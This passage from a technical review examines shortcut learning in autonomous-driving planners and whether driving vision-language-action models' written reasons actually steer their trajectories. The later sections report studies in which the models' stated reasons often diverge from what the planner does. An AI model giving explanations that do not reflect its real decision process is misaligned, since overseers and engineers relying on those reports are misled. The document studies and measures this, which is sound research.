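The recordings can't show whether the pedestrian or the light is the cause, so de Haan and colleagues let policies with different inputs act and compare the results. They divide the input X into n factors and use a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, to choose which factors a policy receives. A single network covers every mask:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

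With two factors, the pedestrian and the light, there are four masks. On recordings, the policies that receive the light look best. When each policy drives, the one that receives only the pedestrian should earn the highest reward. With more factors there are too many masks to try, so the method works as follows:

1. Choose a mask at random, favouring factors that have done well so far.
2. Run the policy for one episode and record its total reward.
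3. Use linear regression to estimate how much each factor adds to the reward.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the mask that the estimates favour.

In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. It also clearly improved the scores in all three Atari games, where the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and in two of them it removed the harm that the previous action had done. They also tried asking the expert what to do when the candidate policies disagreed, which worked in the two control problems but not in the games.

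The method needs factors that correspond to separate things in the world. When De Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the MountainCar inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The method also has to let bad policies act, which on a real road would mean letting a car fail to brake. The researchers did not test it on driving.

### A benchmark that rewards the shortcut

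*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a planner can achieve state-of-the-art open-loop results on nuScenes using only ego status, which is information about its own car, such as speed and acceleration. Guo and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that scores barely change when researchers remove the perception input.

One reason is that nuScenes contains mostly easy driving. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75% of scenes have straight driving. A car travelling straight at a steady 8 m/s will be 24 m further on after three seconds, and a planner can calculate that without seeing the road. If the driver instead brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the calculation is wrong by 4.5 m. But if the driver brakes like this in one scene out of ten and holds a steady speed in the rest, the average error at three seconds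 is only 0.45 m.

This intervention shows that a good benchmark score is no evidence that a planner uses its visual input. It doesn't prove that any particular planner ignores the road, because the average error can stay the same even if individual plans change a lot.

### What PlanT 2.0 learned from its expert

PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed as input. Gerstenecker and colleagues included it in preliminary experiments, but causal confusion made the planner perform worse overall. They then looked for other shortcuts by altering scenes in CARLA. Besides the roadworks experiment, whose result they attribute to the small variety of obstacles in CARLA, they made the following changes.

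| Change to the scene | What the planner does | Likely source, according to Gerstenecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Car placed closer to roadworks in its lane | Doesn't steer more sharply, so its path hits the obstacle | The expert changes lane in nearly the same way every time |
| Car turned by 10 to 15 degrees while oncoming traffic blocks overtaking | Abruptly plans to drive at normal speed | The expert starts to turn only when the road is clear |
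| Car moved to less than 6 m from a parked vehicle that is due to pull out | Plans to drive at 36 km/h, into the vehicle's path | The recordings contain no late cut-ins |
| Speed limit raised from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h before a pedestrian crosses | Plans to stop closer to the pedestrian | Waypoints describe how the car is expected to move, and the planner has to guess its speed |

The result for the turned car closely resembles the one for the dashboard light. In the recordings, a car at an angle beside an obstacle has always found a gap in the traffic, so the angle indicates that the expert has already decided to go. If the planner starts to overtake by mistake, its own angle then becomes a cue to continue. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the jump in speed in all four scenarios they tested, even though they had trained the planner on slightly shifted and rotated positions to reduce such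 effects. Turning the car changes more than one feature, however, because it also changes the relative position and heading of every object in the input.

The parked vehicle shows how a simulator can create a shortcut. CARLA arranges parked cars distinctively in this scenario, so the planner can predict that the vehicle will pull out and brakes before it moves. But CARLA times the pull-out based on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays it. The planner is then close to a vehicle that is still parked, which never happened in training, and it accelerates.

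The speed-limit result shows that removing a misleading input may not solve the problem. When the planner is not given the car's speed, it appears to treat a high speed limit as a sign that the car is moving fast and needs a long distance to stop. If the car is moving slowly, the planner may stop braking or even accelerate towards the pedestrian to match a familiar pattern.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found further faults by watching the planner drive. It scrapes obstacles because the expert passes them very closely, and it keeps driving after a collision because its training data contain only successful drives. It also hits roadside fences, which are missing from its input. The researchers left stationary pedestrians out of the input too, because the planner would otherwise wait for a pedestrian whom CARLA had programmed to wait for the car. Removing objects from this planner's list therefore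 can't show how a policy treats someone waiting at the kerb.

These explanations are plausible, but Gerstenecker and colleagues did not test them by retraining the planner with more varied obstacles or a less rigid expert. When they retrained it without recordings from the town used for validation, its normalised driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. This drop shows how much the planner depends on its training data, but not which part of the data caused which fault. The researchers expect most of the findings to apply to camera-based models trained in CARLA, but are less sure about driving outside CARLA.

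### Using geometry to decide what should matter

In the PlanT 2.0 experiments, the researchers judged for themselves which responses were bad. Guo and colleagues try to automate this judgement with CADET, which audits a trained planner without changing it. CADET works on planners that represent each detected road user as a query, a vector with an estimated position, speed and class.

It first removes each query i in turn and measures how far the plan moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the frame gives an influence Iᵢ between 0 and 1. It then estimates whether the object could physically affect the car:

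ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is how much the object or its predicted movement overlaps the car's path, and τ rises towards 1 as the time to a collision gets shorter. The weight ω depends on the object's class and is higher for pedestrians, for example. The score for a suspected shortcut is the product

Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ)

CADET flags an object if this product exceeds 0.5, unless ρ is at least 0.6, in which case the object is protected. The full formula also includes how much the influence varies between environments, but an audit of single frames can't measure that. The following invented scene shows how the rule works.

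| Object | Influence | Plausibility ρ | Product | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking ahead | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No, protected |
| Van parked well off the road | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Tree | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| Pedestrian waiting at the kerb | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |

Real recordings aren't labeled for shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark, SpurGen. In its 400 scenes, a simple artificial planner brakes for real hazards but also for mailboxes and, only in sunny weather, for billboards.

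| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Geometry only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with the weather or time of day | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Using influence alone also flags real hazards, and using geometry alone flags every tree. The method based on variation misses the mailboxes, because the planner brakes for them in all conditions, and wrongly flags pedestrians, because the planner is rightly more careful around them at night. CADET's F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across artificial planners whose shortcuts varied in strength. However, the benchmark suits CADET, because the artificial planner's legitimate reasons for braking are vehicles in its path and short times to collision, the same quantities CADET uses to judge plausibility.

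Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a planner that uses camera images, on 81 frames from nuScenes. They couldn't use attention maps because SparseDrive's attention code doesn't expose the weights. Removing an object with a geometric score ρ of at least 0.6 changed the plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the plan's size, while removing one with ρ below 0.2 changed it by 0.005. The ratio, about 9.5, shows that SparseDrive's responses agree with the score. The paper takes this ratio as evidence that SparseDrive responds mainly to genuine causes, but the paper also uses the score to define what counts as a cause.

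The most influential implausible object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical plausible one. Guo and colleagues call this reliance "occasionally severe". I think this exaggerates the reliance, because it compares the largest effect among implausible objects with the average effect of plausible ones. With about 40 implausible objects in each frame, the largest effect would be well above their average of 0.005 even if most of the variation were noise. Dividing by the largest movement adds to this problem because some object always gets an influence of 1. On an empty road, CADET can therefore flag an object that hardly affects the plan.

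When Guo and colleagues suppressed the flagged objects, SparseDrive's average error on nuScenes rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m and its collision rate from 0 to 0.08%. They conclude that displacement error can't detect a change in what the planner relies on. That fits the ego-status finding, but we would also expect a shift of less than 0.1 m if the flagged objects had little effect on the plan, or if some of them had been slightly useful. The researchers leave closed-loop tests, which could help decide between these explanations, to future work.

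### Can geometry settle what may matter?

CADET treats other road users as things the car might hit, but drivers also use them as evidence of what may happen next. In the table, the pedestrian at the kerb is standing still outside the car's path, so π and τ are both zero, and the extra weight for pedestrians has no effect because it multiplies zero. If the planner slows down in case she steps out, CADET counts this as a shortcut, and suppressing her query would remove the caution. The same could happen with a car that has stopped in the next lane to let someone cross, or with a parked van that may be hiding a child.

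The score also depends on the detector. Suppose a pedestrian is directly in the car's path but the detector's confidence is only 0.3. With a class weight of 1, ρ is 0.3. If she has the largest influence in the frame, the product is 0.7 and CADET flags her. Guo and colleagues' claim that the method never flags a physically plausible object holds only for objects its own score rates as plausible. They do report that it sometimes flags a slow, distant vehicle that is about to cut in.

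CADET can also make the opposite error. A planner might brake for a car ahead because of its colour, and CADET would protect that car because it is in the way. Because CADET removes objects one at a time, it can also miss two objects that each have the same effect, like the two pedestrians on the crossing. An external standard is still a good idea, but I would use a flag to prompt a person to look at the scene, not to suppress the object automatically while the car is driving.

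### Switching off concepts inside the network

CADET removes whole objects, so it can't show which property of an object the policy uses. Motzkus and Bernhard intervene on smaller parts of the network's internal representation. They mainly study GTRS, a model that chooses the trajectory with the best overall score from many candidates. Separate output layers, or heads, predict each candidate's scores for criteria such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights.

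Just before the heads, the model summarises each candidate in a vector x. Single numbers in such a vector usually mix several unrelated features. To separate them, Motzkus and Bernhard train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds x from a list of activations z, most of which are zero:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ belongs to one neuron of the autoencoder and ideally stands for one concept. The researchers chose a version with 256 neurons, of which at most 64 are active at once. To find out what a neuron represents, they look at the scenes that activate it most and trace its contribution back to the camera image. For example, one group of neurons responds to a car ahead, and another neuron responds to yellow markings at left turns. The researchers say they can't give every neuron a clear meaning.

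Motzkus and Bernhard measure a neuron's effect on each head by replacing its activation with its average and recording how much the head's output changes. They first narrow down the candidates with a faster estimate based on gradients. The "car ahead" neurons affected every head, including the one for traffic lights. They attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often coincides with a junction. The analysis used only the ten scenes that activated each neuron most strongly, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary traffic.

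They also removed whole inputs. In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera did not change the neurons' activations, which is good evidence that the model doesn't use that camera. An engineer would want to know that before relying on the model to change lanes.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its direction from x, which switches off the concept. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with neurons 59, 71 and 177 in GTRS. They chose 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with 177. The table shows the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, where the best possible score is 1.

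| Measure | With autoencoder | Three neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model without an autoencoder scored 0.524, so the change more than recovered the score lost by adding the autoencoder. The model became more cautious, making less progress but committing fewer violations. But the paper doesn't explain what the three neurons represent, so the result doesn't show that a particular shortcut was found and removed. The change may have switched off a general preference for fast trajectories.

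The overall score is also sensitive to small changes. Another version of the autoencoder, with 1,024 neurons, raised it to 0.552 with no neurons switched off, even though an autoencoder is only supposed to copy x. Switching off random groups of three neurons would show how unusual the rise to 0.593 is. A more direct test for a shortcut would be to switch off the "car ahead" neurons when a traffic light is clearly visible and check whether the traffic-light head still gives the right score.

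### Training the reliance away

Tang and colleagues try to prevent shortcuts during training. They start from VAD-tiny, a camera-based planner, and use an idea from causal inference called backdoor adjustment. Suppose the recorded driver slows for a braking vehicle 90% of the time at junctions and 70% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of the braking in the recordings happens at junctions, the driver slows for a braking vehicle in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of cases. But if junctions make up only 25% of all scenes, this figure gives them too much weight. Backdoor adjustment weights each context by how common it is overall:

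P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

In the example, this gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 75%. The adjustment is correct only if z includes every context that influences both the input S and the plan Y.

Nobody has a complete list of such contexts for driving, so Tang and colleagues use clusters instead. They run a trained planner over the dataset and sort its internal vectors into ten typical patterns for objects, three for the map and six for the movement of road users. They then train a new planner, CausalVAD, which estimates the part of each vector that these patterns could predict and subtracts a share of it set by a learned gate. They describe this as an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not a proof that the planner has identified the causes. The typical patterns may also contain information the planner needs.

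On nuScenes, the average error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 m and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. Tang and colleagues altered the car's speed in the input to test how much the planners rely on ego status.

| Speed in the input | VAD-tiny error | CausalVAD error | VAD-tiny, relative to unaltered | CausalVAD, relative to unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.74 m | 0.54 m | 1 | 1 |
| Set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m | 9.4 | 8.9 |
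| Halved | 3.80 m | 2.84 m | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Raised by half | 4.08 m | 3.26 m | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m | 24.7 | 11.1 |

CausalVAD has the smaller error in every row, and Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that it depends less on the car's speed. But except at the unrealistic speed of 100 m/s, its error grows by about the same factor as VAD-tiny's. The training seems to have made the planner generally more accurate without removing much of its reliance on speed. It is also unclear how speed enters VAD-tiny, since the supplement lists no ego-status inputs for this baseline.

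Not all reliance on speed is a shortcut. A car's position in three seconds depends on how fast it is moving now, so a planner that receives the wrong speed should make errors. The results on turns are easier to interpret. VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher on turns than on straight roads (1.07 m against 0.75 m), while CausalVAD's was 25% higher (0.69 m against 0.55 m). This suggests that CausalVAD is somewhat less biased towards driving straight.

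The advantage carried over to closed-loop driving in the Bench2Drive simulator, although Tang and colleagues had trained both planners only on nuScenes. CausalVAD had a driving score of 49.8 and completed 19% of the routes successfully, compared with 42.7 and 14% for VAD-tiny. With the speed set to zero, CausalVAD kept 36% of its score and VAD-tiny kept 28%. These gains are modest, and CausalVAD is still far from robust, since it failed on about four out of five routes.

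In another test, the researchers added noise to the internal vectors for other road users. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's collision rate rose from 0.44% to 1.87%, and CausalVAD's from 0.11% to 0.38%. They regard this stability as proof that they have cut the misleading connections. But a planner that ignored other road users would also be unaffected by the noise. Researchers could rule that out by making a vehicle in the car's path brake and checking that the plan responds, as Guo and colleagues do in their synthetic scenes.

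## Do the reasons a driving model states match what it does?

In tests of recent vision-language-action models, the stated reasons only partly match what the models do. The reasons often fit the scene and sometimes the manoeuvre, but changing their meaning usually alters the planned trajectory far less than blanking the cameras does.

Suppose a VLA approaches our zebra crossing and outputs "slow down for the pedestrian". The text could mislead us in two ways. The planner might produce the same trajectory whatever the text contained, or the text might affect the trajectory but depend little on the pedestrian. Researchers test for the first problem by editing the text and for the second by editing the scene.

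### From text to trajectory

The models in these tests first generate reasoning c from a context x, which consists of the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt. They then generate a trajectory a:

p(a, c | x) = p(c | x) p(a | c, x)

The last term contains both x and c, so the network can plan from the images without using the text, even though it writes the text first. The design partly determines how easily it can do this.

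- AutoVLA uses one language model for both steps. Its vocabulary includes tokens that stand for physical actions, so it writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with the trajectory. Every action token can draw directly on the words before it.
- NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by diffusion, which means refining random noise step by step. The language model's internal representation guides this process.
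- ORION answers a series of questions about the scene. Its planner receives one vector from the language model, the embedding of a special planning token, instead of the text itself.

In other models, the trajectory doesn't depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, because writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Training on written reasoning may still improve such a model's driving, but the text it produces doesn't necessarily explain its trajectory.

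### What developers hope to gain

Alpamayo's developers train it to write what they call a chain of causation, which links each driving decision to the things in the scene that caused it. One hope is that a model with broad general knowledge can reason through situations that are rare in driving data. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fallen tree blocking the lane, where the model could work out that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows the car to cross into it.

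Written reasons could also make a driving model more transparent, because people can read them without special training. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) proposes also using them in software that, while the car is driving, compares each trajectory with the stated manoeuvre and raises an alarm if they disagree.

According to *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo's developers found that rewarding good reasoning alone made the model's trajectories worse, so they added a reward for trajectories that match the reasoning.

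However, better driving is not evidence that the text is accurate. Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, and a human annotator judged the text. The trajectories often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

### Rewriting the model's reasons

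Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model's reasoning text steers its trajectory, reported in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images and all other inputs fixed, replaced the model's reasoning with an edited version, and had the model generate a new trajectory. For our crossing, the edits would look roughly like this:

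| Edit | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Original | Slow down because a pedestrian is on the crossing. |
| Paraphrase | Reduce speed, as somebody is walking over the crossing. |
| Delete | (nothing) |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length |
| Swap | Keep speed to follow the car ahead. (taken from another scene) |
| Rewrite | Speed up because the crossing is empty. |
| Negate | The path is clear, so there is no need to slow down. |

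A language model wrote the paraphrases and rewrites, and the negations followed a fixed template. The researchers used a second language model to classify the decisions and check that the rewrites and negations had changed them.

Any new wording can shift the output a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of the paraphrase in the same scene:

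Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the ADE between the trajectories produced from the edited and the original text. To compare models, Δ is divided by the change from blanking the cameras. For example, if a negation moves the plan by 0.7 m, a paraphrase moves it by 0.5 m and blanking the cameras moves it by 2.5 m, the effect of the negation is (0.7 − 0.5)/2.5 = 8%.

The experiments used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language annotations to nuScenes, and 349 recorded driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds for each. The table shows the average effects as percentages of the blanking response.

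| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler had an average effect of about 16%, while changing its content had an average effect of only about 3%. These models evidently respond more to whether the reasoning section contains normal text than to what the text means. A row of dots is also an unusual input, so a large response to it doesn't show that the model was using the reasons the dots replaced. One content change had a larger effect than the 3% average, as rewriting the decision moved AutoVLA's plan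 by 8% to 10%.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but all three changes to the content noticeably changed the plan. Deletion probably had so little effect because the original text mostly repeats what the network has already extracted from the images. Similarly, removing one of two pedestrians from a crossing may not change the plan. A researcher who tested only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the text has no influence.

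Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5 but responded strongly only to the rewrites. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in their later training, which for Alpamayo-1.5 also included reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and trajectory, but the comparison covers only two models.

### How large should the effect be?

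Manalu and colleagues regard even 19% as weak. The percentage is hard to judge by itself, because a model with blanked cameras still receives data on the car's recent motion and can continue in much the same way. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's plan by only 3.3 m on average.

Changing the reasons Alpamayo-1.5 stated moved the end of its 6.4-second trajectory by an average of 2.1 m more than paraphrasing them did. If a rewrite replaced a steady speed with gentle braking at 1 m/s², a planner that followed it would end about 20 m short of the original endpoint. But if a rewrite changed a small nudge from left to right, a shift of about 2 m would be expected. The average combines changes of speed and direction, so separate results for each would be more informative. If many of the rewrites concerned speed, the planner can't have followed most of them fully.

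Ignoring the text can also be safer. If someone replaces the reasoning with "the crossing is empty" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake. Foutter and colleagues define a strict form of faithfulness in which the scene can affect the action only through the text. A model that met this definition would drive towards the pedestrian whenever its text didn't mention her. Developers therefore have a good reason to let the planner use the images directly, but then the text explains the trajectory only partially at best.

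### Removing the object the text names

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the text depends on what is in the scene. They removed the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and let the model write new reasoning and plan again. ORION was not part of this test. The edits took several steps:

1. Extract the object's name from the model's reasoning and check that it refers to a single object that can be removed.
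2. Find the object in the images, outline it, and follow the outline through every frame and camera view in which it appears.
3. Correct the outlines by hand.
4. Fill in the background with ObjectClear, an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections.
5. Discard cases where the object or its glare is still visible, or where the edit left an obvious flaw.

ObjectClear was chosen after five people rated the results of three editing methods. It averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The final set contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

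The researchers then read all the new reasoning and compared it with the trajectories. None of it treated the removed object as still present. This shows that the text depends on the images, but it is fairly weak evidence that the stated reasons match the model's plan. A model that merely described the road would also stop mentioning a removed truck, even if the truck had never affected its plan.

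The trajectories did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet the trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't count them, so we can't tell how common they are. They also didn't compare these results with the effect of removing an object the model had not mentioned. If removing an unmentioned object changed the reasoning or the plan just as often, the named object would have no special role.

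### Left, right and curved roads

Text can also describe a trajectory correctly without influencing it. Manalu and colleagues measured how well the text and trajectory agree by taking unedited outputs whose reasoning described a planned move to the left or right and checking on which side the trajectory ended.

| Model and dataset | Trajectory ends on the stated side | Agreement | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
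|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, even though editing that text barely changes the plan. Both can be true because the same images and navigation instruction can produce the word "left" and a trajectory to the left. An engineer could use the text to predict the manoeuvre, but not to find out why the model chose it.

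For the Alpamayo models, the agreement is no better than chance. Some of this may be due to the test, which uses the car's sideways position at the end of the trajectory, with no stated correction for bends in the road. Yu and colleagues warn that following a curve can look like changing lanes when measured this way. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, it ends about 64²/(2 × 500) = 4.1 m to the right of its initial heading. If it also nudges 1 m to the left, it still ends 3.1 m to the right, so a stated nudge to the left is counted as a mismatch. AutoVLA's 7 m gap suggests that many of its scenes involve full turns, for which a gentle bend matters much less.

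Bends alone probably can't explain the result, though. If they go left and right equally often, they should roughly cancel out in the medians, and nudges of 1 m to either side should leave a gap of about 2 m. The gap for Alpamayo-1.5 is 0.01 m. Perhaps the car often returns to the centre of its lane before the trajectory ends, or never makes the nudge. Measuring the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane would help distinguish these cases.

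Yu and colleagues compared the text with the trajectory by hand for 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5, in simulations reconstructed from real drives. They first set aside 50 outputs whose reasoning was unreliable. In 43 of these, the text did not fit the scene, for example because the "car ahead" was in the next lane. Reasoning was reliable in 16 of 42 cases for lane changes and 61 of 75 for staying in the lane.

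Among the 100 reliable outputs, 74 trajectories matched the text. This is much higher than 46%, but it also covers easier statements, such as following the car ahead. One person did most of the labelling, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rates don't measure how often mismatches occur in everyday driving.

The mismatches seem to matter for safety. Seven of the 26 trajectories that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched it. Yu and colleagues also asked four language models to detect the mismatches. With raw coordinates, the models' F1 scores were 0.56 to 0.62. Adding each trajectory's position relative to the lane raised the scores to 0.65 to 0.82, which supports the suspicion that raw coordinates are misleading on curves.

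### Can the models tell which objects matter?

*CausalDriveBench* approaches the question by asking models about causes and checking their answers. It divides the visible objects in nuScenes scenes into three groups:

- An active object is affecting the car now. Removing it during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- A dormant object has no effect at present but could have one within half a second, after a single realistic change.
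- A distractor is visible but meets neither condition.

In the crossing example, the pedestrian on the stripes is active, someone waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a van parked well off the road is a distractor. The dormant group is useful because the person at the kerb would count as irrelevant under CADET's geometric score.

A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes. An independent check of 365 of the 7,285 questions then found three errors. The labels are still judgements about what would have happened.

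The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models. The general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, which builds on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%. Four models did worse than guessing, so their scores probably reflect a bias towards particular answers or trouble with the format, as well as poor causal reasoning. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, which they say is why ORION scored 0% on multiple-choice questions.

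On average, the driving models were 6.8 percentage points more accurate on active objects than on distractors, while the general-purpose models were 6.5 points less accurate on active objects. Training for driving seems to make models more likely to treat any visible object as relevant.

Across 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and trajectory error was about −0.1, so models that answered better did not plan noticeably better. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from fairly strongly negative to moderately positive. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show whether any one model's reasoning influences its own trajectory.

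In a further test that comes closer to that question, the researchers described a change to the scene in words, such as a red light instead of a green one, and asked for a new trajectory. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its trajectory in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. However, the camera images still showed the original scene, so a model that relied on them more than on the prompt would also fail.

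The benchmark includes 1,000 reference trajectories for these altered scenes. Language models and planning tools synthesised them, and automatic checks rejected those that hit another road user or left the drivable area. Error is measured against these references, so a model that stops safely a few metres earlier gets a larger error, although its plan may be just as good. Finding that a model's trajectory didn't change when the scene did is more informative, because this compares the model with its own original plan.

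### Are reasoning and planning decoupled?

According to Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that written reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan. Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and the textual information in the prompt. The models could still plan well without the reasoning or the images, but they planned worse without the textual information. This shows that a model can learn to plan without writing reasons, but not that a model trained to write reasons ignores them, so Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning text of trained models.

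A small experiment of the same kind in *CausalDriveBench* seems to support the hypothesis. In one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light, the researchers replaced the reasoning of four models with five incompatible versions, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The trajectories hardly differed when the models had the camera images. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, began to follow the text once the researchers masked the images. Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the text even when they masked both the images and the car's past motion.

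That conflicts with the effects of 14% to 19% that Manalu and colleagues measured for the same model. Their result deserves more weight because it comes from 349 driving events and three seeds rather than a single scene. The lack of any effect from contradictory instructions is also surprising, given that the model had almost no other information to use. The replacement text may never have reached the action expert. Manalu and colleagues passed the edited text and the paraphrase through the same route so that their method would not itself cause differences between the two.

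Yu and colleagues cite two other studies that find a closer link between stated reasons and actions. VLADriveBench changed the reasoning of ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, and concluded that the text influences Alpamayo-1.5's actions but not ORION's. This agrees well with Manalu and colleagues' results, despite the different setting. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input and found that the trajectory changed 5.3 times as much when the written reasoning also changed. That is weaker evidence, because a severe disturbance could alter both outputs without either influencing the other.

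The hypothesis therefore fits ORION well and AutoVLA fairly well, but it is too strong for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to the meaning of its text than AutoVLA did, even though AutoVLA's design connects text and actions most directly, by putting them in a single sequence.

### Training models to give better reasons

If a model's text has little influence, developers could train it to reason more thoroughly before it decides. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* tests this with counterfactual reasoning about whether an accident would have happened without a particular cause. The researchers fine-tuned five general vision-language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on accident videos. One version of each model wrote counterfactual reasoning before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed, and the other did not.

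The added reasoning did affect the decisions, mostly by making the models more cautious. On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases with counterfactual reasoning and 25% without it. Inserting a sentence unrelated to danger raised the 69% to 79%, while a warning raised it only to 72%, so the model was responding to the added text but not to the danger it described.

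The researchers then masked different parts of the videos. Human participants changed their decisions mainly when the object that caused the accident was masked. With counterfactual reasoning, the same model changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was masked, 55% when an irrelevant object was masked and 52% when a random part of the background was masked. Its visual attention overlapped with the cause about as much with the added reasoning as without it. In these models, the text influences the decision but doesn't make it depend more on the object that caused the accident. They are general models with a small set of possible decisions, so released driving VLAs may behave differently.

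This extra caution could look like better driving. In an additional test on a nuScenes-based dataset, counterfactual reasoning reduced the share of trajectories with a sideways movement of at least 0.3 m from 8.9% to 3.1%. In scenes where the recorded driver made such a movement, the share fell from 17.9% to 6.0%. The average error can still be low because the recordings are mostly of straight driving.

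Foutter and colleagues instead reward agreement between the steps of the reasoning. Their critic, a vision-language model called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- between the scene and its description
- between the description and the justification
- between the justification and the decision
- between the decision and the trajectory
- between the justification and the trajectory.

On about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, 61% of outputs were consistent overall after this training, compared with 43% after training for trajectory accuracy alone. The average trajectory error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 m. Google's Gemini model judged the results and had also labelled the critic's training data, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network could plan from the images and then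 write a matching account.

They also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their planner's text and trajectory both responded appropriately, and were correctly linked, in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. That is too few scenes to establish a difference. The planner's trajectory responded appropriately in 21 scenes but its text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that its written reasons did not properly account for.

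## How far can explanations support a claim of robustness?

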